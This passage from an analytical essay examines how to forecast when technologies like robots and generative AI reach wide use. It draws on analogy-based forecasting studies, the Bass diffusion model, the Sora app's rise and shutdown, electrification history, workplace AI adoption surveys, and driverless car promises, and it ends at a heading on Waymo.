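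The conflicts also involved no dates, since experts had to say whether a takeover would succeed, not when. Green and Armstrong found only one relevant experiment on timing, by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who asked 123 people how long they would need for a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic, but those who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish before their own estimate. That supports looking at past cases, although a computer assignment is very different from a new industry.

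### The Bass curve and the sales of new products

Companies that launch new products have a forecasting problem closer to the one in stage claims. They need to know how fast people will buy something that nobody has bought yet, and they often borrow the answer from an earlier product. The usual tool is the Bass model, which the marketing researcher Frank Bass published in 1969:

dY/dt = p(m − Y) + q(Y/m)(m − Y)

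Y is the number of people who have bought the product so far and m is the number who ever will, so m − Y is the number who have yet to buy. The first term stands for innovators, who buy regardless of what others do. The second stands for imitators, whose purchases increase as more people own the product. The coefficients p and q set the strength of each group. Over time, Y follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, then flattens.

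In a market of 100 households with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4, two households buy in the first year. In the second year, innovators account for about two more purchases and imitators for about 0.8. New purchases peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, which is about seven. If q is 0.8 instead, they peak after about four and a half years. The date therefore depends heavily on q, which nobody can measure before the launch.

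Forecasters get around this by taking p and q from an earlier product. In the 1990s, for example, managers at a satellite television company had to decide whether subscriptions would grow more like colour television in the 1960s or cable television in the 1980s. They chose cable. Bass and his colleagues called the method "guessing by analogy".

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested it on a larger scale, with American sales figures for consumer electronics. They used 23 products from before 1995, such as fax machines, camcorders and laserdisc players, to forecast sales of 21 later ones, such as DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. They compared several ways of choosing p and q and measured the average error in each year's forecast as a percentage of the product's average annual sales.

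| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, known afterwards | 14% |
| The best earlier product, picked with hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 earlier products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59% |
| The single most similar | 65% |
| One earlier product at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69% and 103%, from two studies |

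Picking the most similar product was not significantly better than picking one at random. The researchers judged similarity on 13 features, including whether a product was portable, whether it provided entertainment and how many days an average earner had to work to afford it. For DVD players, the error was 113% using the closest match and 16% using the average of the five closest. Averaging several products generally helped, but most of the gain came from the first five or six.

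For conflicts, by contrast, pooling all the analogies made forecasts worse. One possible reason is that experts who had lived through a similar dispute could tell which case was closest, while a checklist of product features was little help in predicting how fast people would buy. A stage claim about robots is probably more like the checklist, because it also starts from visible features such as how often a demonstration succeeds.

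Even the better methods were off by about half, and the test favoured them. Goodwin and colleagues assumed that forecasters already knew the final size of the market, which the researchers calculated from the new products' later sales. They also excluded earlier products with less than five years of sales figures, which they acknowledge can bias the sample towards survivors. Imitation was stronger among the newer products, perhaps because of the internet or rapidly falling prices, so forecasts based on the older ones tended to underestimate the speed of growth.

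The errors in the table are in sales per year, so they don't translate directly into months of delay. But these forecasters already had a finished product and a launch date. Someone who predicts that robots will have their ChatGPT moment in 2030 also has to predict when the product will be finished and launched.

A later review, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014), found that published forecasts for new products almost always gave a single figure rather than a range.

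### Deriving a date from several sources

The two sets of tests suggest a better way to get from a stage to a date:

1. Define the end point, so that everyone can tell whether a past technology reached it.
2. List at least five or six technologies that once stood at a similar stage, including some that failed and some that are still on the way.
3. Describe each one as it looked at that stage, and rate its likeness to the new case before writing down what happened next.
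4. Decide in advance how the ratings will count.
5. Report how many never arrived, along with the shortest and longest times among those that did.

The third step is difficult because everybody knows how GPT-2 turned out. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts in their study so that experts wouldn't recognise them, and the same method could work here. One person could describe each technology without naming it, and another could rate it from the description. Some raters would still recognise GPT-2, but fewer would recognise the obscure failures that people usually leave out.

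The chance of arrival within a given time T is then

P(arrives within T) = P(ever arrives) × P(takes no longer than T, if it arrives)

Suppose the list contains five equally similar technologies. Three became widely used after two, four and ten years, a company abandoned the fourth, and the fifth is still not widely used after twelve years. Two of the five were widely used within four years, so the chance of wide use by then is 40%, and it doesn't pass one half until ten years. Someone who looked only at the technology that took four years would have predicted wide use in four years.

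For robots, the list might begin with language models and video generation, and it should certainly include driverless cars. It should also include Heinrich Ernst's block-stacking robot arm from 1961, as a case that still hasn't reached the next stage. A rater could reasonably give the arm a low score because it didn't learn from data, but the reason should be recorded. A list this short can't give a precise probability, but it can show that 2030 is one of several possible outcomes.

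### Ruder's "ImageNet moment"

Enough time has passed to score two older stage claims. Sebastian Ruder, who worked on natural language processing (NLP), made the first in 2018 in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, published in The Gradient. NLP is the field that builds programs to handle human language, and Ruder compared its progress to earlier progress in image recognition.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers published in 2009 and turned into a yearly contest. In 2012 a neural network beat the next best entry by 41%. Researchers then found that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other image tasks, even those with few examples. By 2018 hardly anyone in the field trained an image model from scratch.

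Most people working on language still downloaded only word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words, and had to train the rest of the model themselves. Ruder thought this was about to change because three new systems pretrained the whole model on text. One was GPT-1 and another was ULMFiT, which he had helped create, so he was predicting the success of his own approach.

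He first asked what had made ImageNet so useful, and settled on its size and how well it represented the problems of its field. He then looked through the available language tasks for one with both properties, and judged predicting the next word to be the best. Text was free and unlimited, and doing the task well required many kinds of knowledge. For example, continuing "The service was poor, but the food was" requires knowing that "but" signals a contrast and that people call food delicious.

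Ruder then thought it "very likely that in a year's time" people in the field would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. He based the one-year estimate on the new results, which had improved on the best previous systems across many tasks, by 10% to 20% in several cases. He did not base it on ImageNet, whose breakthrough came three years after its publication.

He was right. Google released BERT a few months later for anyone to download, and by the summer of 2019 it and similar models had become the normal starting point for language research. He had also made the prediction easy to check by specifying who would do what, and when.

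Ruder's prediction was modest, though. He expected researchers to keep adapting a model to each task, as they did with images. He doubted that a single model could capture everything that some tasks needed, and he thought most common sense was hard to learn from text alone. GPT-3 weakened both doubts within two years. The analogy with ImageNet helped him foresee the next step, but not the later step of using a model without adapting it to each task, because image recognition had not taken that step.

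One success proves little about such claims in general, and people probably remember this article partly because its forecast came true. But Ruder's forecast was more careful than most stage claims about robots. He used the analogy's source to identify a cause, checked whether that cause was present, and didn't assume the same timeline.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3.5 in 19 months

OpenAI's claim about its own video generator turned out very differently. In *Sora 2 is here* (30 September 2025), OpenAI called the first Sora model, from February 2024, "in many ways the GPT‑1 moment for video" and said the new model "may be the GPT‑3.5 moment for video". Language models took 45 months to get from GPT-1 to GPT-3.5, using METR's date for GPT-3.5. By OpenAI's account, video took 19 months, so r was about 2.4.

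In the same article, OpenAI placed video at GPT-1 in February 2024 and at GPT-3.5 in September 2025. The two labels give very different forecasts if video is assumed to progress at the pace of language models. Counting from the first label, video would reach its ChatGPT stage in July 2028. Counting from the second, it would get there in eight months, in May 2026, which is 26 months earlier than the first forecast. Forecasts for robots also change a lot if they use video's pace instead. If robots were at GPT-1 in April 2026 and moved as fast as OpenAI thought video had, they would reach GPT-3.5 in November 2027.

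OpenAI explained the labels by what the models could do. With the first Sora, video generation began to seem to work. For example, the model could keep track of objects that went out of sight. Sora 2 was better at physics. When a basketball player missed a shot, earlier models might move the ball into the hoop anyway, but in Sora 2 it bounced off the backboard. OpenAI gave no success rate and hedged with "may be", so nobody can show that the claim about capability was false.

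The company also hoped for adoption. On the same day, it released Sora as a free iPhone app that let people put themselves and their friends into short videos and share them. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI had envisioned another ChatGPT moment.

For a few weeks, the Sora app's launch made the analogy with ChatGPT look convincing. Sherwood News reports that the app reached a million downloads in five days, although people needed an invitation and an iPhone. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* says that this was faster than ChatGPT, but it can't have been much faster, since ChatGPT had a million users after five days.

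Interest in Sora then faded. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives estimates by the research firm Appfigures of 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. December is usually a good month for apps because people receive new phones. February downloads fell to about 1.13 million, roughly a third of the November peak, according to ProPakistani (2026). By late January, people had downloaded Sora 9.6 million times, according to ForkLog. ChatGPT took half as long to reach an estimated 100 million monthly users.

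Downloads count everyone who tries an app, but fewer people kept using Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts its peak at around a million users a day, soon falling to less than half of that, and its losses at roughly a million dollars a day. In-app purchases brought in about $2.1 million altogether, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*. That would have covered about two days of losses, though most of Sora's income came from people who paid for ChatGPT.

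On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. It shut down the app on 26 April, just under seven months after launching it, but outside developers kept access until September. The company told CNN (2026) that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. It also dropped plans for video in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described that decision as part of a turn towards business customers. Disney had agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora, but withdrew before paying anything.

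"GPT-3.5 for video" failed as a forecast of adoption. Sora had a much better model than its predecessor, a simple app, free access and a famous owner, which are the things people usually credit for ChatGPT's success. But most of its users had no frequent use for it, and each request was expensive. A clip took minutes to make and needed far more computing power than a page of text. Comparing the quality of two models reveals neither problem, and robots may well share the problem of cost.

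### Video generation after Sora

The end of Sora is much weaker evidence about video generation as a technology. When OpenAI announced the closure, its best video model ranked 19th on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, well behind models from Google, xAI and two Chinese companies. Sora had also already lost the lead in users. Kling, a video generator owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, compared with Sora's 4.7 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026).

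Rivals kept improving after that. By November 2026, typical clips lasted 15 to 30 seconds and buyers expected sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). At least one of the three best models was open, so anyone could download it. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reports that the latest version of Kling makes 30-second clips in 4K, and that the cheapest rate for a new rival, Vidu Q4 Preview, was 0.09 yuan per second. At that price, a 30-second clip costs 2.7 yuan, or about 40 US cents. The same article describes growing demand from makers of short AI dramas.

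DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reports that Kling completed a funding round of 19.8 billion yuan in early November, which valued it at about $18 billion, more than the market value of its parent company. But the article also lists remaining problems. A character's face could change from one shot to the next, noodles twirled unconvincingly, and Chinese shop signs came out as gibberish. Creators often had to pay for several attempts to get one usable clip, so the real price was higher than advertised.

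Whether video has had its ChatGPT moment therefore depends on whether one counts users or viewers. Kling's 7.8 million monthly users in March were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's estimated number after two months. But a single maker of short dramas can reach a large audience with AI video, and user counts leave those viewers out. Measured by viewers, AI video may spread widely without any one app becoming famous, and the analogy with ChatGPT could not be used to date that kind of success.

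Some of the progress also comes from outside video generation. 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5, a general language model, can make a promotional film by writing code, finding material and adding a voice, in one case for about two dollars. The result is closer to animation than to Sora's realistic scenes, but it is easier to correct, because changing a shot means changing a few lines of code. OpenAI's two labels covered only progress from one video model to the next, not this route.

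The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, from October 2026, reports that the company was considering bringing Sora back. A list of sources made today should describe Sora as a product that failed within seven months, but that entry may need to change.

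## How long wide use takes once a technology works

Sora worked, and people could use it for almost seven months, but it never came into wide use. Forecasts often run such steps together, so that "robots will work by 2030" turns into "robots will be everywhere by 2030". Four events are worth keeping apart:

1. A method works, meaning that researchers can show it doing something new.
2. Someone sells a product that customers can rely on without a researcher standing by.
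3. A large share of the people or firms who could use the product do so regularly.
4. The technology changes output, prices or jobs enough to appear in national statistics.

The diffusion lag is the time between a technology first working and its wide use. For language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the first event. The second came sometime between the launch of GPT-3's paid API in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The third is under way, and people disagree about how far it has gone.

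### Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoids will soon be dexterous, made a similar division in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* in August 2026. He thinks people make badly wrong predictions because they jump from one time scale to another.

| Time scale | Brooks's figure | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| From research idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | about 60 years of work on neural networks before today's language models |
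| Hype | none given, but fast | "AI agents" were on no San Francisco buses in mid-2025 and in most AI advertisements there a year later |
| From solid product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, begun in 1991, which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | over 50 years of use at scale | home electricity, container shipping |

Brooks includes hype, though it isn't a step towards wide use, because people confuse it with progress in research. He also describes a "gold rush" after a method works in the laboratory, when major improvements arrive about every six months. Someone who watches only that phase will expect the later ones to go just as fast.

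An earlier post, Brooks's *Deployment at scale takes decades*, gives a robotics example of the wait between a method and a product. In 1985, Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently published a way for a robot to correct its map when it recognises a place it has already visited. Hundreds of people then worked on the idea, and it took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Cheap graphics chips made for other purposes helped a great deal.

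When Brooks gives twenty years for software, he is mostly thinking of businesses that rebuild their work around it. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in three years and eight months, but it isn't a clear counterexample, because people can ask a chatbot for a recipe without changing how they work. His main example is Unix, the operating system on which Linux was modelled, which took decades to win partly because Microsoft Windows already had the users. Since Windows was software too, the example shows how long one operating system took to displace another, not how long software takes to reach wide use.

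Brooks also chose his own examples, and they all support the same conclusion. When a reader suggested in the comments that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied, "There is no reason to assume that this time is different". Economists' measurements show that the reader was at least partly right.

### How adoption lags have shortened

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Both papers found that newer technologies spread faster.

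| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

These lags are estimates of how long a technology takes to arrive in a country. Wide use comes later, and the economists measure separately how intensively people use the technology after it arrives. But the average lags overstate the wait in rich countries, because they include many poor countries, where most technologies arrived late.

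Part of the shortening comes from measuring from different starting points. The measurement starts with a General Motors prototype for electric vehicles and a Bell Labs cell for solar power, but with the commercial launch in Norway for 4G. The 4G data also include everyone within reach of a network, even those without a 4G phone. If every measurement started at the first prototype, the drop would be smaller, though some of it would probably remain.

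Fink and colleagues also fitted a trend to the lags. For rich countries it is

ln(lag) = 3.673 − 0.00678 × (year of invention − 1820)

which halves the lag about once a century. For a technology invented in 2022, the formula gives about ten years. The year of invention explains only a fifth of the variation between lags, though, so the ten years are a loose guide. Chatbots beat them easily, because people in many countries could open ChatGPT on the day it came out. A household robot has more in common with an electric vehicle, which somebody has to build, ship and repair.

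### Why factories gained late from electricity

American factories took decades to switch to electricity after it became available. The economist Paul David described this slow adoption in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer", which people who expect AI to spread slowly have cited ever since. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, and 3% of homes had electric light, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his work. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

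The productivity gains came even later than the motors. For about three decades, manufacturers' output relative to the labour and capital they used grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

David and Wright attribute the delay to how factories worked. A steam engine turned heavy shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. At first, owners mostly added electric motors to this arrangement, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. That saved some energy but left the building unchanged. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. Workers could also rewire one department without stopping the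 rest.

To get those gains, an owner had to build a new factory while the old one still ran. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* notes that owners also had to change how they recruited, trained and paid workers, and that some may have struggled to imagine a factory where everything was different.

Electricity prices also fell substantially in real terms after 1914–17, once large regional power stations took over from generators in individual plants. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped push the real hourly wages of industrial workers 50% to 70% above their level a decade earlier, which made saving labour more worthwhile. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found large gains from electricity and emphasises finance and infrastructure in explaining why many owners still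 went without it. The forty years electricity took to reach half of factory power therefore reflect American conditions as well as the nature of electric motors, and there is no strong reason to expect another technology to take the same time.

David argued in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed that computers had done so little for productivity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, another summary, he noted that people then were about as far in time from the first microprocessor as people in 1900 had been from the first power stations. Skeptics objected that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David answered them with further evidence in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*.

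Giving employees a chatbot and leaving their jobs unchanged is the AI equivalent of adding a motor to the old shaft. A company can reorganise an office without pulling down a building, which should make the delay shorter, but reorganising still costs money. *AI Deployment and Productivity* (Nomura and Tatsumi, 2026) argues that the bottleneck for most firms is their ability to fit AI into their operations, and that this work may at first absorb part of what they gain.

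### How far generative AI has spread

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or code, such as ChatGPT. The most useful American data on its use come from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed a representative sample of adults aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives their figures for users, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives those for weekly use and working hours. The polling firm Gallup put a similar question to about 24,000 employees in February, as Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports. TechInformed gives the latest figure from the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

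| What the survey counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 | Equitable Growth |
| Employees who use AI at work | 50% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45% | May 2026 | Equitable Growth |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 39.2% | second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Businesses that use AI | just over 21% | second quarter of 2026 | TechInformed |
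| Employees who use AI at work every day | 13% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| Working hours in which generative AI helped | 6.3% | second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Working hours saved | 2.2% | second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |

All of these could be accurate descriptions of the same country. Someone who wants AI to sound ubiquitous can quote 62%, and someone who wants it to sound marginal can quote 2.2%. The share of hours is much lower than the share of users because

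share of hours assisted = share of workers who use it × share of their hours in which they do

If weekly users work as long as everybody else, they used AI for 6.3 / 39.2, or 16%, of their hours, which is about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The share of hours distinguishes a person who tried a chatbot once from a programmer who uses one all day, which "ever used" does not. But it relies on people's memory of their own week, and their estimates of the time they saved are rough.

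Many workers who use AI for their jobs use it only occasionally. In a Census Bureau survey, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 30% of those who used AI for their work had not used it in the previous week, and 24% had used it every day that week.

Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% to 45%. The share of work hours spent using it grew proportionally faster, from 4.1% to 6.3% over roughly the same period, so people who already used AI were also using it more. In professional, scientific and technical services, 69.5% of workers used it for work by the second quarter of 2026, up from 52.4% a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

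The business survey gives lower figures because it counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. A third survey, by the Atlanta Fed, estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Federal Reserve economists (2026) compared the three surveys and attributed the gaps partly to how each survey phrased its questions, how much use it required to count as adoption, and what respondents knew, since an owner may not know that the bookkeeper uses a chatbot.

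In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its business survey to ask about AI used in any business function, rather than only "in producing goods or services", so figures from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. Growth since then has been slow. Between December and May, 17% to 20% of firms used AI, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In 2023 firms expected much faster growth than they achieved, but their forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was about right.

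*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". Nearly 14,000 workers saw a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupations and reported which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But no task had an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks had one above 50%.

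The exceptions give some clues about what slows adoption. Forecasts based on job content put AI use among medical secretaries, who handle sensitive records, at 61%, but only 16.8% used it. By contrast, 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used it, about twice the predicted rate. The researchers think that workers' freedom to decide how they do their jobs affects adoption. Experience matters too, since people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. If most of the learning only has to be done once, people will keep using AI for more of their work even if the models stop improving.

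### Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known case of someone inferring directly from a working method that a profession would change also comes from medicine. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

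Those ten years have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Yet training programmes offered a record number of places for new radiologists that year, and average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

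Mousa gives several reasons. Most of the models looked for one condition in one kind of scan, and they often did worse at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers were reluctant to let software work alone. Radiologists spent less than half their time reading images, and when reading became faster, doctors tended to order more scans.

Hinton's forecast is weak evidence about what AI can do, because a model could outperform a radiologist at reading scans without anyone losing a job. It is better evidence about the time between the first event and the fourth. Radiology is also heavily regulated, and mistakes in it can kill people, so other office work may change sooner.

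### The dispute over "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) draw on this history to forecast that AI will transform the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, "on the timescale of decades". They call this the median outcome, not a certainty.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the route to wide use into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Developers improve a model, then build products on it. Users learn to work with those products, and finally organisations and laws change. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they therefore warn readers not to treat a disappointing model as support for their view or a brilliant one as evidence against it. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century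 technology, even though better computers are available.

They also object to much of the evidence for rapid adoption. "Deployment is not diffusion", they write, since a company can release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day without many of them using it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis went from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They object to the usual chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and ends before the hard part of adoption begins.

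Their opponents have three main answers. One is that AI needs no new devices. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops, and electricity needed wires and eventually new factories, but people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it made AI spread only slightly faster. They say the spread feels much faster because people now have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as it appears, instead of waiting years until they can afford it.

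A second answer is that AI is already spreading unusually fast. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* found that people were taking up AI faster than most technologies in history. The comparison depends on what is counted, however. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* puts workplace adoption on par with that of personal computers in the 1980s, which was fast but not unprecedented. In one of the better replies to the September guide, a commenter on the newsletter's website agreed with most of its criticism of the chart but pointed to AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than almost any before it. That revenue suggests people are using the products, since customers don't usually keep paying for things they never use.

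The third answer, that AI can do part of the work of adopting itself, is the most important because it would make AI different from every technology in the diffusion data. An agent can connect a company's old software to a new system, rewrite its manuals and teach its staff, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. A July 2026 survey described in Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* suggests that a sizeable minority of workers already hand over whole pieces of work. The comparison with past technologies also assumes that AI belongs among them. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, grants that the effects may come gradually at first but argues that this would not show that AI is a normal technology.

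The argument works well for tasks such as writing software to connect two databases, but much less well for getting permission. An agent can draft a hospital's privacy policy, but the hospital still has to approve it. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a related argument made in February 2026 by Citadel Securities, an American trading firm, that even if AI systems improve themselves, people won't necessarily adopt them at an accelerating rate. OpenAI still sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models.

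In a footnote to the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. That judgment looks less certain given METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

### What 2026 shows, and what would settle it

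Narayanan and Kapoor said that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. National statistics so far are mostly consistent with this. In May 2026 the two cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios, but part of that growth came from building data centres, which shows only that investors expect wide use of AI.

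The clearest sign on the other side comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Evidence from other countries is mixed, and employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners. If AI is the cause, part of the fourth event has begun before the third is complete, which we would not expect from the history of electricity.

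The share of working hours is probably the best single number to watch, because it is hard to raise without real use. The present data allow very different forecasts of when AI will help with half of all working hours:

| Assumption | Date |
|---|---|
| The share keeps growing by the same percentage each year | about 2034 |
| It takes as long from 5% to 50% as electricity did in factories | about 2045 |
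| It keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year | about 2061 |

The first and last dates, 2034 and 2061, both extend the rise from 4.1% to 6.3%, treating it as 21 months of growth. The earlier date suits people who expect rapid change, and the later one suits those who expect it to take decades. Neither is very realistic, because most technologies follow an S-shaped curve and because an hour with some help from a chatbot is a much weaker form of adoption than a machine that runs on electricity.

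The two paths will eventually diverge enough to tell apart, but not soon. By mid-2028, constant percentage growth would bring the share to about 10% and constant steps would bring it to about 9%, a difference that a survey might not detect. By mid-2030, the figures would be about 17% and 11%. Adoption by medical secretaries could provide evidence sooner. If it rises quickly towards the predicted 61%, privacy rules and cautious employers are weaker barriers than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

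## Driverless cars and humanoid robots in service

Driverless cars are the closest older case to robots, because they also move among people and can injure them. Companies have been promising them for long enough that we can compare the promises with the outcomes. Humanoid robots have a much shorter record, but some of their makers have had to publish sales figures before listing their shares.

### From Dickmanns's van to paid rides

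In 1987 a van drove itself for about 20 kilometres along an empty German motorway at around 90 km/h. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had fitted it with cameras and computers. In 1995 his team sent a Mercedes saloon from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic. The car did about 95% of the driving, and its longest stretch without human help was about 158 kilometres.

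The American military research agency DARPA then organised races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first, in the Mojave Desert in 2004, and the best travelled about seven miles. At the Urban Challenge in November 2007, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a disused air base, and six of the eleven finalists completed the course. If driverless cars had a GPT-2 moment, this was probably it, since the method worked but nobody would have trusted those cars in a city. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 began the project that became the company Waymo.

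Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 155 months after the Urban Challenge. Language models took 45 months to go from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, so cars progressed at about 0.29 times their pace. If robots were at the GPT-2 stage in August 2026 and progressed as slowly as cars did, they would reach the equivalent of ChatGPT in July 2039, rather than in May 2030 at the pace of language models. Even the 2039 date is optimistic, because a taxi service in a few suburbs is a much smaller event than ChatGPT.

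### What companies promised in the 2010s

| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | in 2017 a few hundred people in Phoenix could, with an employee at the wheel |
| August 2013 | Nissan | several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | none by 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford | a taxi without steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | none; Ford's self-driving partner closed in 2022 |
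| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | no such drive by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors | large robotaxi services in big cities in 2019 | first paid driverless rides in 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
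| March 2018 | Waymo | up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | about 3,000 cars in late 2025 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | none in 2020; a small service with safety monitors began in 2025 |

Brin's prediction came closest. The table is somewhat unfair because people collect the promises that failed and forget the cautious ones. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, discussed whether the cars were three years away or thirty, and said it was a bit of both. He correctly expected them to come first to places with good weather and easy roads. His answer was more useful than any date in the table because it explained why the wait would differ from place to place.

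Several companies gave up on driverless cars. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, when Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off. Apple dropped its car in 2024. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, sold driverless rides in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and California suspended its permits. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise when it stopped funding the service.

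A list of sources covering only Waymo would leave all of this out. Most of these companies had capable engineers and a car that worked in demonstrations.

### Waymo in late 2026

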